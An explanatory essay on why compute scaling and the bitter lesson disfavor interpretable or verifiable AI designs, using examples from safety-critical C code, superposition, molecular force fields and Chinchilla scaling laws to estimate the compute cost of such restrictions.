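# Why scaling economics and the bitter lesson work against analyzable AI architectures

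## Analyzable designs in software and in neural networks

An analyzable architecture is a neural network design restricted in advance so that people can understand how it works or tools can prove how it will behave. Software engineers have long restricted programming languages for the same reason. In code that flies an aircraft or runs a reactor, they forbid some of the language's features and accept clumsier programs so that they can check them. The most capable AI systems have no comparable restrictions. Their developers use general designs and gain capability largely by adding data and computing power. That strategy fits what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, which is that general methods that exploit more computation have, over time, beaten methods with human insight built in. Whether these developers would ever accept a restricted design depends on its benefits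 and drawbacks, which a very small program can illustrate.

### A program with two features taken away

The C code below stores sensor readings and adds them up. It keeps them in a linked list, a chain of records that each point to the next.

```c
struct node { int value; struct node *next; };

struct node *store(struct node *list, int value) {
    struct node *n = malloc(sizeof *n);     /* claims memory at run time */
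    n->value = value;
    n->next = list;
    return n;
}

int sum(struct node *list) {
    if (list == NULL) return 0;
    return list->value + sum(list->next);   /* calls itself */
}
```

The program allocates memory for each new reading with `malloc`. The function `sum` is recursive: it calls itself once for every record in the list. Each call occupies a block of memory, called a frame, in a region called the stack until it returns. If a frame takes 32 bytes, 1,000 readings need about 32,000 bytes of stack, and a million need about 32 million. The code does not limit the number of readings, so static analysis, which checks a program without running it, cannot establish an upper bound on the program's memory use.

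Now forbid both features:

```c
#define MAX 100
static int readings[MAX];                   /* claims all memory in advance */

int sum(int count) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count && i < MAX; i++)
        total += readings[i];
    return total;
}
```

One hundred integers of 4 bytes each take 400 bytes. If the main program has a frame of 48 bytes and `sum` one of 32, the stack never holds more than 80, and the data fit in 480 bytes whatever the sensor does. (The program also has no room for a 101st reading. That is the price.)

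The method carries over to large programs. The compiler records the frame size of each function, and a tool draws the graph of which function calls which and adds up the frame sizes along the path that uses the most stack. In *The Power of Ten*, a set of coding rules from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Holzmann explains the bans on recursion and `malloc`. Without recursion, the graph has no cycles, so every path through it ends. Without `malloc`, a running program can get more memory only from the stack, so a bound on the stack also bounds the program's total memory use. Holzmann also bans function pointers, which let a program choose the function to call while it runs, because a tool that cannot determine which function is called may be unable to rule out recursion.

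AdaCore's *Examples*, in the manual for GNATstack, a commercial tool of this kind for Ada, shows the difference with two programs. The first reverses a five-element array, and the tool gives it a bound of 376 bytes that the engineer can rely on. In the second, two procedures call each other, and one of them holds an array whose size depends on a run-time calculation. For that program the tool prints "472+?" and warns that the worst-case figure is not accurate. Industrial language subsets such as MISRA C and SPARK apply the same principle to many more features.

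### What a neural network computes

A neural network is also a program, but almost everything specific to it is stored in a long list of numbers called weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −3, the sum is −2, so the neuron outputs 0. Neurons' outputs are called activations. They vary with the network's input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A layer is a group of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel, and its activations are the inputs to the next layer.

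Nobody picks the weights by hand. Training starts from random values and measures the loss, a number that grows with the network's error. A language model's task is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the loss over a text of N tokens as

Loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens).

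If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.25, that position adds 1.39 to the sum, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. The training program moves every weight slightly in that direction and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, adds a mechanism called attention. The network holds a list of numbers for each position in the text, and attention lets each position take in information from earlier positions, in proportions that depend on their contents. At the word "it", for instance, the network can draw on the noun that "it" stands for. Ordinary layers between the attention steps transform the numbers at each position separately. Finally, the network turns the numbers at the last position into a score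 for every token in its vocabulary.

Anyone who has the file can print every weight of such a model, just as anyone can print the source code of `sum`, but the printed weights do little to explain the model. In the C program, the variable `total` has one job, and its name records that job. Training rewards only a lower loss, so nothing in it favors keeping one job to one number. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) scored individual weights on ten separate slices of held-out data and counted a weight as interpretable only if its score stayed reliably above a set threshold. About 1 percent of the weights passed in a dense model, one in which nearly all weights are nonzero. In two models whose training had forced most weights to zero, roughly 10 and 15 percent of the remaining weights passed, so the restriction helps considerably but still leaves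 most of the weights unexplained.

### Superposition

One candidate explanation for the jumble is superposition, a network's storing of more concepts than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents a feature of its input (say, that the text is in French) as a direction in the space of its activations. Two neurons span a plane, and a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. But suppose a model would do better by tracking three features: that the text is French, that it is computer code, that it is a recipe. It can assign them three arrows 120 degrees apart:

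French = (1, 0), code = (−0.5, 0.87), recipe = (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer stores the features that are present by adding their arrows. The next layer reads a feature back by multiplying the stored pair by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, adding the two products and applying a ReLU. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the equations x = Wf for storing and f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b) for reading, where f lists the features, the columns of W are the arrows, and b is a list of adjustable constants, all zero in this example.

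| Features present | Stored activations | Read back: French, code, recipe |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only French is present, the raw readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the two false ones to zero. When two features are present, both are read at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as for a text with none of the features. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together, as is the case for these three. It also prevents a human reader from interpreting the neurons individually. The first neuron is 1 for French and −0.5 for either code or a recipe, so it does not stand for any one feature.

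Elhage and colleagues got their arrows by training small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 percent, it kept all five, as a pentagon. Neighboring arrows in a pentagon overlap by 0.31, so a ReLU alone no longer removes the false readings. Subtracting 0.31 before applying the ReLU removes them, but also reduces the true reading from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this trade-off for such models in general.

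The arrangement is far more attractive in a real layer, which has thousands of dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds at most n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues conjecture that trained networks in effect noisily imitate much larger networks that have few connections and no overlaps. If so, a design that forbids overlap has to build more of the larger network explicitly and spend the compute it requires. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far the toy results carry over to large models, and three years later *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) still listed superposition as a hypothesized cause of the difficulty of interpreting networks.

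### Three things a restriction might buy

People who call a design analyzable can have different benefits in mind. One is interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand the model. In a small language model with few connections, for example, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues traced the choice between a single and a double closing quotation mark to a circuit with nine connections.

Another is that a tool can prove something about the model. Verifiability is the degree to which a stated property can be proved for all inputs in a defined range. It requires a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. If the first input of the earlier neuron with weights 0.5 and −3 ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, the weighted sum cannot exceed 1. The ReLU never outputs less than 0, so the output lies between 0 and 1 for every input in these ranges. We can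 prove this without knowing what the neuron is for. People can also understand code when a tool cannot prove the property they want. Many programmers would find the recursive `sum` the more readable of the two versions, but it is the one that the tool cannot bound.

The remaining benefit is that a monitor, human or automatic, can read the model's intermediate steps. Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates two conditions for this text to be useful. Legibility is whether a human can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a human would need to reach the same output. The corresponding design restriction would prevent long reasoning outside the text. The weights would remain as unreadable as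 before, and reading the text of one run would not prove anything about the next.

All of these restrictions are imposed before training. Post-hoc interpretability, which has long dominated the field, leaves the design alone and analyzes the finished model. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) count interpretability as built in if the understandable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. A post-hoc tool can look informative and still fail that test. For instance, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a model's activations. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe's success shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) cite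 a more worrying earlier result about sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into simpler features. On an automatic test of how explainable the features are, autoencoders for networks with random, untrained weights scored nearly as well as those for trained networks.

Building the structure in does not guarantee meaningful features either. Gao, Meng and colleagues warn that a sparse network's features may still mix several concepts, and that designs often keep a side channel for uninterpreted information because performance suffers without it. Post-hoc analysis also has a large commercial advantage because it leaves the model's capability untouched. AdaCore's *The GNATstack Tool* describes a software counterpart for programs that use the awkward features anyway. Engineers can supply the missing facts by hand, such as the possible targets of a call, but a reliable bound may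 then take a fair amount of manual work.

### The tax and the question of who pays it

The interpretability tax and the verifiability tax are the extra cost of matching an unrestricted model's capability with a model that people can understand or tools can verify. The natural unit is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = computation the restricted design needs to reach a given loss ÷ computation the unrestricted design needs to reach the same loss.

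Researchers already measure improvements to unrestricted models by how much more computation the older method needs to reach the same loss. *LeRoPE* (2026), which proposes a change to how transformers keep track of word order, reports this figure. The same measure applies to a restriction, except that the new design needs more computation than the old one.

Mack and colleagues built a transformer that passes information through an interpretable bottleneck in every layer. They trained a version with 1.3 billion weights on 20 billion tokens, to a loss of 2.81. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within 1 percent of that loss after 3 billion tokens. The bottleneck model needed 6.7 times the data, and each token took 1.22 times as long to process, so it used about 8 times the machine time to reach a similar loss. Mack and colleagues put the range at 8 to 14 times for models of this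 size.

Comparing models at equal capability shows how much extra computation the restricted model needs. At equal computation, its loss would be worse by some fraction of a unit, and nobody can say offhand how much that fraction matters. Matching capability also prevents a design from looking good on interpretability merely because it is less capable, since weak models are often easier to analyze than strong ones. Jan Leike, in the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, prefers to measure extra computation rather than lost benchmark points for a similar reason, since computation translates more directly into money. Leike measures the extra computation when the model is in use, which also matters because a developer trains a model once and then runs it for every customer.

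The measure is imperfect because two models with the same loss can still differ on particular tasks. The multiplier may also change with scale, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) allows for this by defining it as a function of the computation spent. Even a constant multiplier of 8 would raise the cost of a $1 million training run to $8 million, which a generous funder might cover, but it would add $3.5 billion to the cost of a $500 million run. Published estimates of the multiplier differ even in their order of magnitude. Madsen and colleagues, whose company builds interpretable models, report a small offset that does not grow with scale, while Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that their own sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the computation of dense ones.

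The term "tax" comes from AI safety, where an alignment tax is the extra cost of making a system behave as intended. Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two ways of dealing with it, which are to reduce the tax or to find actors willing to pay it. Even if research reduces the tax, someone has to pay what remains, and Leike thought even 10 percent might be too much in a competitive market because customers can easily switch to a cheaper rival. Makers of aircraft software do pay a cost of this kind. Who would pay it for a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available, and why?

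## Why general methods have beaten hand-built structure

Developers of frontier models use general designs largely because such designs have beaten hand-built ones before. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) bases its argument on 70 years of these wins. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, but a researcher in the middle of a project has a more or less fixed amount of it, so nearly the only way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, and it is satisfying. But not long after the project ends, far more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge limits what anyone can do with it. That knowledge has complicated the program in ways that suit the old scale, and adding it took time away from methods that improve with computation. Progress levels off until somebody succeeds with the opposite approach. Sutton names two methods that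 seem to improve with computation indefinitely: search, which means trying a great many possibilities, and learning.

### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching roughly 200 million positions a second at its peak. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, and Sutton recalls that they were not good losers. But Sutton understates how much Deep Blue also relied on human knowledge. Michael Nielsen points out, in notes on the essay, that it judged positions by about 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One feature gave a rook half the usual credit for an open file if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn, and Deep Blue's builders considered it critical in the second game of the match. A general method won without such expert help some twenty years later,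 when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from the rules alone by playing against itself. Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Sutton claims that general methods win "ultimately", so researchers can't use his claim to decide what to build this year.

Computer Go followed the same pattern as chess two decades later. Programmers worked hard to encode human knowledge so that programs could search less. That knowledge proved irrelevant or even harmful once others combined large-scale search with a value function, which estimates who is winning and is learned from self-play.

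In the 1970s, the US defense research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate the probabilities from recordings. The statistical entrants won, and deep learning later used even less human knowledge and more data.

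Early vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, for simple solid shapes called generalized cylinders, or for SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. Convolutional networks replaced these with learned features but kept the assumption that the same small group of weights should scan every part of the image, so that the network treats a cat in the left corner like a cat in the right. In 2020 the Vision Transformer dropped that assumption. It cuts the image into patches and lets attention relate any patch to any other. According to lydianottingham's blog post *the bitter lesson six years on*, it overtook convolutional networks once its training set exceeded 300 million images.

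### What a restriction does to learning

A network's weights can represent an enormous range of functions, and training picks one. A design restriction removes some of the candidates in advance. Suppose the rule to be learned is y = x², and the designer builds in the assumption that x and −x give the same y. A measurement at 2 then also settles the value at −2, so the restricted model needs about half the data. If the true rule is instead y = x² + 0.1x, the restricted model may still be more accurate while data are scarce, because the error from its false assumption is small compared with the unrestricted model's errors. But the best it can do across positive and negative inputs is y = x², which is off by 0.1 at x = 1 however much data it gets. The unrestricted model keeps improving with more data and eventually becomes more accurate.

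Even a true restriction can do harm if it interferes with training, which works by making small changes to the weights. If a designer allows only the weights −1, 0 and 1, small changes are impossible, and training may never find an excellent network that the restriction permits. A restriction can also require unusual operations that run slowly on standard chips.

Building a true restriction into a network saves more when the restriction would be hard to learn from examples. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate this difficulty in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*. Machine-learned interatomic potentials (MLIPs) are networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Designers can teach such a network a symmetry through data augmentation, for example by adding rotated copies of each training structure. Covering the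 rotations of one atom's surroundings finely enough takes about 20,000 copies, which is feasible, especially since a large dataset already contains similar surroundings at many angles. The order in which the atoms are listed should not matter either, but 30 neighboring atoms have about 10³² possible orderings, too many to cover with copies. Nearly all current designs therefore ensure that order has no effect, but researchers disagree about whether to build in rotational symmetry.

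### Protein structure without built-in rotation

Sutton lists symmetries among the things designers should stop building in. Molecules are a demanding test of that advice, because their symmetries hold exactly and researchers can build them into a network or leave them out.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had a lot of geometry built in. Its last stage attached a coordinate frame to each amino acid and described the side chains by their torsion angles. This stage was equivariant, meaning that rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. During training, carefully tuned penalties discouraged chemically impossible shapes. AlphaFold 3, described in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), replaced this stage with a diffusion module, which starts from random atom positions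 and repeatedly removes noise from them. The module has no frames and no built-in equivariance. Earlier tests had shown that AlphaFold 2 lost little accuracy without most of its built-in geometry, and frames designed for amino acids were awkward for DNA, drugs and other molecules that AlphaFold 3 had to handle. AlphaFold 3 is more accurate on proteins than AlphaFold 2 and covers far more kinds of molecule.

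AlphaFold 3 still kept some hand-built structure. Most of its main trunk maintains a record for every pair of components, in 48 blocks that Abramson and colleagues left largely unchanged. The model uses these records to update one another in triangles, since the positions of A relative to B and of B relative to C limit where A can be relative to C. *OpenFold3*, an open model of the same type, still relies on this scheme, and *TurboPairFormer* (2026) describes a faster way to compute it. The new freedom also led the diffusion module to invent plausible structure in parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues largely fixed this by adding predictions from an older AlphaFold model to the training data, because the older model drew such parts as long, loose loops.

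*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a project at Apple, removed the pair records and triangles as well. Its largest model, a fairly standard transformer with 3 billion weights, is competitive in accuracy with the specialized designs. But it learned from some 160,000 experimental structures and about 9 million predicted by earlier models, so its training data still contains some of what the hand-built geometry contributed.

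### Rotation at larger scale

AlphaFold 3 changed many things at once, but Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of symmetry in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024). They simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide, then trained an ordinary transformer and one with built-in equivariance to predict the next moment from the two before it. With few training scenes, the equivariant network did much better, though the ordinary one caught up when it trained on rotated and shifted copies for thousands of passes. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant network still had about half the ordinary one's loss at every computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations.

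At its observed rate of improvement, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times the computation to halve its loss. The compute multiplier therefore favors the restricted design here. In practice the advantage may be much smaller, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations. Two of their models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant code used the chips less efficiently.

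Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, got a result even less favorable to the bitter lesson. They trained four kinds of MLIP on up to 34 million molecules and measured how fast the loss fell as computation grew. The exponent in the table gives that rate, and the last column converts it into the share of the loss that remains after a tenfold increase in computation.

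| How the network handles rotation | Exponent | Loss remaining after 10× computation |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in symmetry | 0.142 | 72% |
| Equivariant vectors | 0.173 | 67% |
| Distances and angles only | 0.255 | 56% |
| Higher-order equivariant features | 0.403 | 40% |

If these rates held, the gap would widen with every increase in scale. Encouraging symmetry during training did not have the same effect: when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh penalized the unconstrained network for errors on rotated copies, its exponent stayed the same. (A different form of encouragement did help in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025). A small transformer that learned to keep its internal representation consistent under rotation had a force error of 255 meV/Å, compared with 600 for one that only saw rotated examples.)

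Larger unconstrained models have done better than these rates would suggest. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave a plain transformer with a billion weights only the atoms' types and coordinates and the molecule's overall charge and spin. Its predictions of energies and forces were competitive with those of an equivariant network that had the same training budget. In its early layers, attention between two atoms fell roughly with the inverse square of their distance, as electrostatic forces do, and dropped away at around 6 to 12 ångströms, where designers usually place the cutoff by hand. Bigi and colleagues scaled a design without built-in rotational symmetry to 730 million weights. On a standard test of finding stable materials, it scored 0.924 out of 1, against 0.925 for the best equivariant model. It needed more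 passes through the data to reach that score, which is based on predictions averaged over many rotations.

*A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (Qu, Wood and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, comes closest to showing the advantage of hand-built structure disappear. The researchers tested a model with 85 million weights with and without hand-designed encodings of angles and distances. On 4 million training structures, removing the encodings raised the force error by 10 percent and the energy error by 8 percent. On 102 million structures, it raised the force error by less than 3 percent and lowered the energy error slightly. The model also ran 3.6 times as fast without the encodings. A smaller model, with 35 million weights, still did clearly better with them on the larger dataset, so more data alone was not enough to remove the advantage.

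Ngo and Ravanbakhsh probably reached a different result partly because of the unconstrained network they used for comparison. They found transformers unstable at scale for this task, so they used a network that passed messages between neighboring atoms, and every model had to fit on a single 40-gigabyte chip. Short training does not explain the result, because the gap also grew when they made 100 passes over a small sample. On present evidence, models in this field no longer need built-in rotational symmetry for top accuracy. But models without it are not clearly better, and below the largest scales, building it in is often still the better choice.

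### Energy conservation

Most designers in the same field still want one restriction, which is that forces come from differentiating a predicted energy. This works because the force on an atom is the downhill slope of the energy, f = −dE/dx. Moving an atom around a closed loop then takes no net energy, whatever the arrangement of atoms or the network's weights. This property is verifiable in the strict sense because it follows from the design. Predicting the forces directly is two to three times as fast but doesn't guarantee it.

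*The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) says that atomic modeling seems to be approaching its own bitter-lesson moment, but argues for keeping one built-in constraint, the conservation of energy. The paper compares simulations of liquid water using networks with and without this constraint. Without it, tiny errors in the forces kept adding energy, and the water heated up by about 7,000 degrees per nanosecond. With a general-purpose model that predicts forces directly, the water heated ten times faster. An artificial thermostat could hold the temperature down, but at the strongest setting it slowed the molecules' diffusion about fivefold, which cancelled the time saved by using the faster, unconstrained network.

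Designers also can't teach energy conservation with altered copies of the data, as they can with rotation, because it concerns how the forces change from point to point. Ordinary test scores can miss the problem too. In their 2026 study, Bigi and colleagues report that direct-force models with equal or better test accuracy often do worse in actual use. The remedy in both studies is to combine direct forces with energy-based ones. Developers can first train a network on direct forces, which takes less compute, and then fine-tune it to conserve energy. In a simulation, they can correct direct forces with energy-based ones every eighth step, which takes only about 20 percent longer than using direct forces throughout. Even Qu and colleagues, who prefer to leave rotation and long-range effects to learning, keep energy conservation built in.

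### Critics of the bitter lesson

About a week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that deep learning's successes relied on a lot of human design. Convolution, for example, builds in the human assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in an image, and Brooks thought that making a network learn this would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture, collect the data and write the labels. Brooks thought general methods had only moved the human effort to places where nobody counted it. He argued that a fair comparison would look at total cost, including electricity and training runs that only very large companies can afford.

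The Vision Transformer showed that convolution is dispensable given enough images. The point that effort moved elsewhere has held up better, as the machine-made training data for AlphaFold 3 and SimpleFold show. Transformers also have structure of their own. Brehmer and colleagues describe their ordinary transformer as hardly free of built-in assumptions. It ignored the order of its inputs, and it improved substantially when they forced each object to move as a rigid whole. In Qu and colleagues' model, attention between all pairs of atoms remained useful at every scale. Removing it from the large model without encodings raised the energy error by half. But this structure is permissive. It lets distant atoms influence each other, and the model learns how during training.

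Brooks also argued that chips were no longer improving fast enough for the lesson to continue. Nielsen agreed that improvement would slow, but guessed that computation per dollar might still grow a millionfold or more over the next few decades. Nielsen's own objection is that the lesson doesn't apply to every problem. Nobody trains a neural network to be an operating system or a pocket calculator, because people know how to write those. Nielsen also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who calls some problems in lattice field theory nearly hopeless for networks without built-in symmetries. DeepMind's Danilo Rezende, whom Nielsen quotes too, thinks the lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. Language fits that description fairly well, so this objection is of little use to anyone who wants to restrict a language model.

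Sutton's 2019 essay ends with a wish for agents that can discover as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have discovered. A model that learns from human text contains a great deal of what people have discovered. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton questioned whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson at all, and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If Sutton is right, those systems will contain even less human knowledge.

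### Restrictions that are not there for performance

The symmetries, the chess features and the models of the vocal tract were all meant to make the system perform better, and Sutton's argument is about how long such help lasts. An analyzability restriction is meant to make the model easier to analyze, and its designer may expect the model to perform worse from the start. For example, a ban on recursion in aircraft software can be worth having even if it doesn't make the software faster. Read strictly, the bitter lesson is not an argument against such restrictions.

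The mechanism behind the bitter lesson still applies to analyzable architectures, because a restriction has the same effect on the loss whatever the reason for imposing it. An analyzable architecture may also fare worse than an equivariant one. Molecules have the rotational symmetry that an equivariant architecture builds in, but nobody has established that language can be modeled well with few connections or with a separate location for each concept.

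Sutton says built-in knowledge always brings an early benefit. Equivariant networks spread through chemistry because they were more accurate on the small datasets of the time, so users had a reason to adopt them whatever happened later. A restriction that only makes a model easier to understand has no such early benefit, so people will adopt it only if they want the understanding enough to give up capability for it.

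Energy conservation is close to an example. Chemists accept a slower network in return for a guarantee that it conserves energy, though no regulator requires it. But their situation is unusually favorable. The property fits into one short equation, guaranteeing it slows the network by a factor of two or three, and a simulation without the guarantee can go visibly wrong within a nanosecond of simulated time. The chemists who accept the slower network are also the ones whose results would otherwise be useless. Nobody has a comparable equation for honesty in a language model, and developers can sell the model without one.

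## How a design constraint becomes a bill for computing power

A restriction that makes a language model easier to analyze will usually raise its loss, and a developer can buy the loss back with more computation. How much more depends on how fast computation lowers the loss. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results. It takes its name, Chinchilla, from a model they then built with its help:

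L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the model's number of weights, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A and a determine how much a larger model lowers the loss L, and B and b do the same for more data. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, since nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss.

DeepMind's published numbers for this formula were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded b too coarsely. Their version is

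L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

DeepMind's numbers implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per weight, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected numbers imply about 20.

### How the loss falls with computation

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to compute the model's output and four to work out how the weights should change. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes about C = 6ND operations, so if total computation is fixed, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens.

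Suppose a developer makes the model 1 percent larger and cuts the data by 1 percent. The size term falls by about 0.35 percent and the data term rises by about 0.37 percent. At the best split these two changes cancel, which means that

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N shows that the best size grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)). Both terms then shrink in proportion to 1/C^(ab/(a+b)), and with the corrected numbers

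L − E ≈ 2,710 / C^0.1783.

Ten times the computation leaves 66 percent of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the computation. Because the exponent is small, even a mild restriction takes a lot of extra computation to offset. If a restriction raises the reducible loss by 10 percent, the developer needs 71 percent more computation to bring it back down.

Two amounts of computation will serve as examples. The smaller, 10²⁰ operations, is close to what Mack and colleagues used for their largest bottleneck model. The larger is 10²⁶ operations, which the biggest training runs have probably exceeded, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

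| Computation | Best size (weights) | Best amount of data (tokens) | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.85 billion | 20 billion | 0.736 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 0.063 |

### What later work has changed

The second row extrapolates far beyond DeepMind's largest models, which had little more than 16 billion weights. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, which is half the reducible loss in that row. They also find that at 10²⁶ operations or more, the best ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per weight. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and still confirmed its general advice.

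The form of the law is more doubtful. It adds the effects of model size and data as if they were independent, but *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, shows that they interact. The additive law mispredicts the loss of models that are very large or very small for their data. Raising the sum of the two terms to one more fitted power cut the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3, though it made little difference on DeepMind's own measurements.

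The Meta study also has a more awkward result for anyone estimating how much computing power a restriction requires. Two laws fit the same set of runs closely but gave very different values for the loss floor, E. The additive law put it at 0.45, and the new law put it at 0.03. Both could fit because none of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so runs of this size can't be used to determine the floor.

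Loss also leaves out part of what customers pay for. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have roughly the same loss from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their capability scores are 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful attempts at tasks. A restriction could help or hurt that stage, and a multiplier calculated from pretraining loss would not include the effect.

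### Three kinds of penalty

A restriction can enter the formula in three places, and where it enters matters more than how large it looks in a small experiment.

A design constraint may waste a fixed share of the computation. If the restricted design gets a tenth of the benefit from every operation, its reducible loss is 2,710/(C/10)^0.1783, and it needs 10 times the computation to match the unrestricted design at every budget. At equal computation, its loss is higher by 0.37 at the small budget and by 0.03 at the large one. The multiplier stays at 10 even as the gap in loss shrinks, so a developer who tracked only the gap might wrongly conclude that the penalty was disappearing.

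A restriction may instead lower the exponent, so that each further increase in computation helps less. If the unrestricted exponent is c and the restricted one is c′, matching the loss an unrestricted design reaches with computation C takes a multiple of C that grows in proportion to C^(c/c′ − 1). This happened with the LSTM, the standard network for language before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries what it remembers forward in a fixed-length list of numbers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* trained small versions of both and measured exponents of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's computation to bring the reducible loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. By extrapolation, the gap was about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets.

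Finally, a restriction may raise the floor. This would happen if the restricted design could not express some regularity in language, however large the model.

The table shows the multiplier for one example of each. The budgets are the unrestricted model's. The second row assumes a multiplier of 10 at the small budget and the same ratio of exponents as the LSTM.

| Penalty | Multiplier at 10²⁰ | Multiplier at 10²⁶ |
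|---|---|---|
| Constant waste | 10 | 10 |
| Worse exponent | 10 | about 2,100 |
| Floor higher by 0.05 | 1.5 | about 7,700 |

In the small experiment, the higher floor appears to require little extra computation. But by 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations, the unrestricted model's loss has fallen to the restricted model's floor, and after that no amount of computation lets the restricted model catch up. With the worse exponent, catching up always remains possible in principle, but it would take 2,100 times the computation of a frontier run, which a developer can't fund. Even if the exponent were only 10 percent worse, the compute multiplier would grow from 10 to 46.

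These figures depend heavily on the exponents, which are hard to measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates total progress from 2012 to 2023 at about 3,400-fold, but changing the gap between its two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives a range of 500-fold to 36,000-fold. The models in that study had at most 29 million weights. A restriction could also have a better exponent than the unrestricted design, as some of the equivariant networks for molecules did. But a developer who has seen only small runs can't tell which kind of penalty a restriction carries, which is a reason not to risk a frontier run on one.

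### From a multiplier to a delay

A developer who won't pay for k times the computation can wait. Training methods improve, so that each year the same capability takes less computation by some factor g. After t years the restricted design needs k/g^t times the original computation, and this falls to 1 when

t = ln k / ln g.

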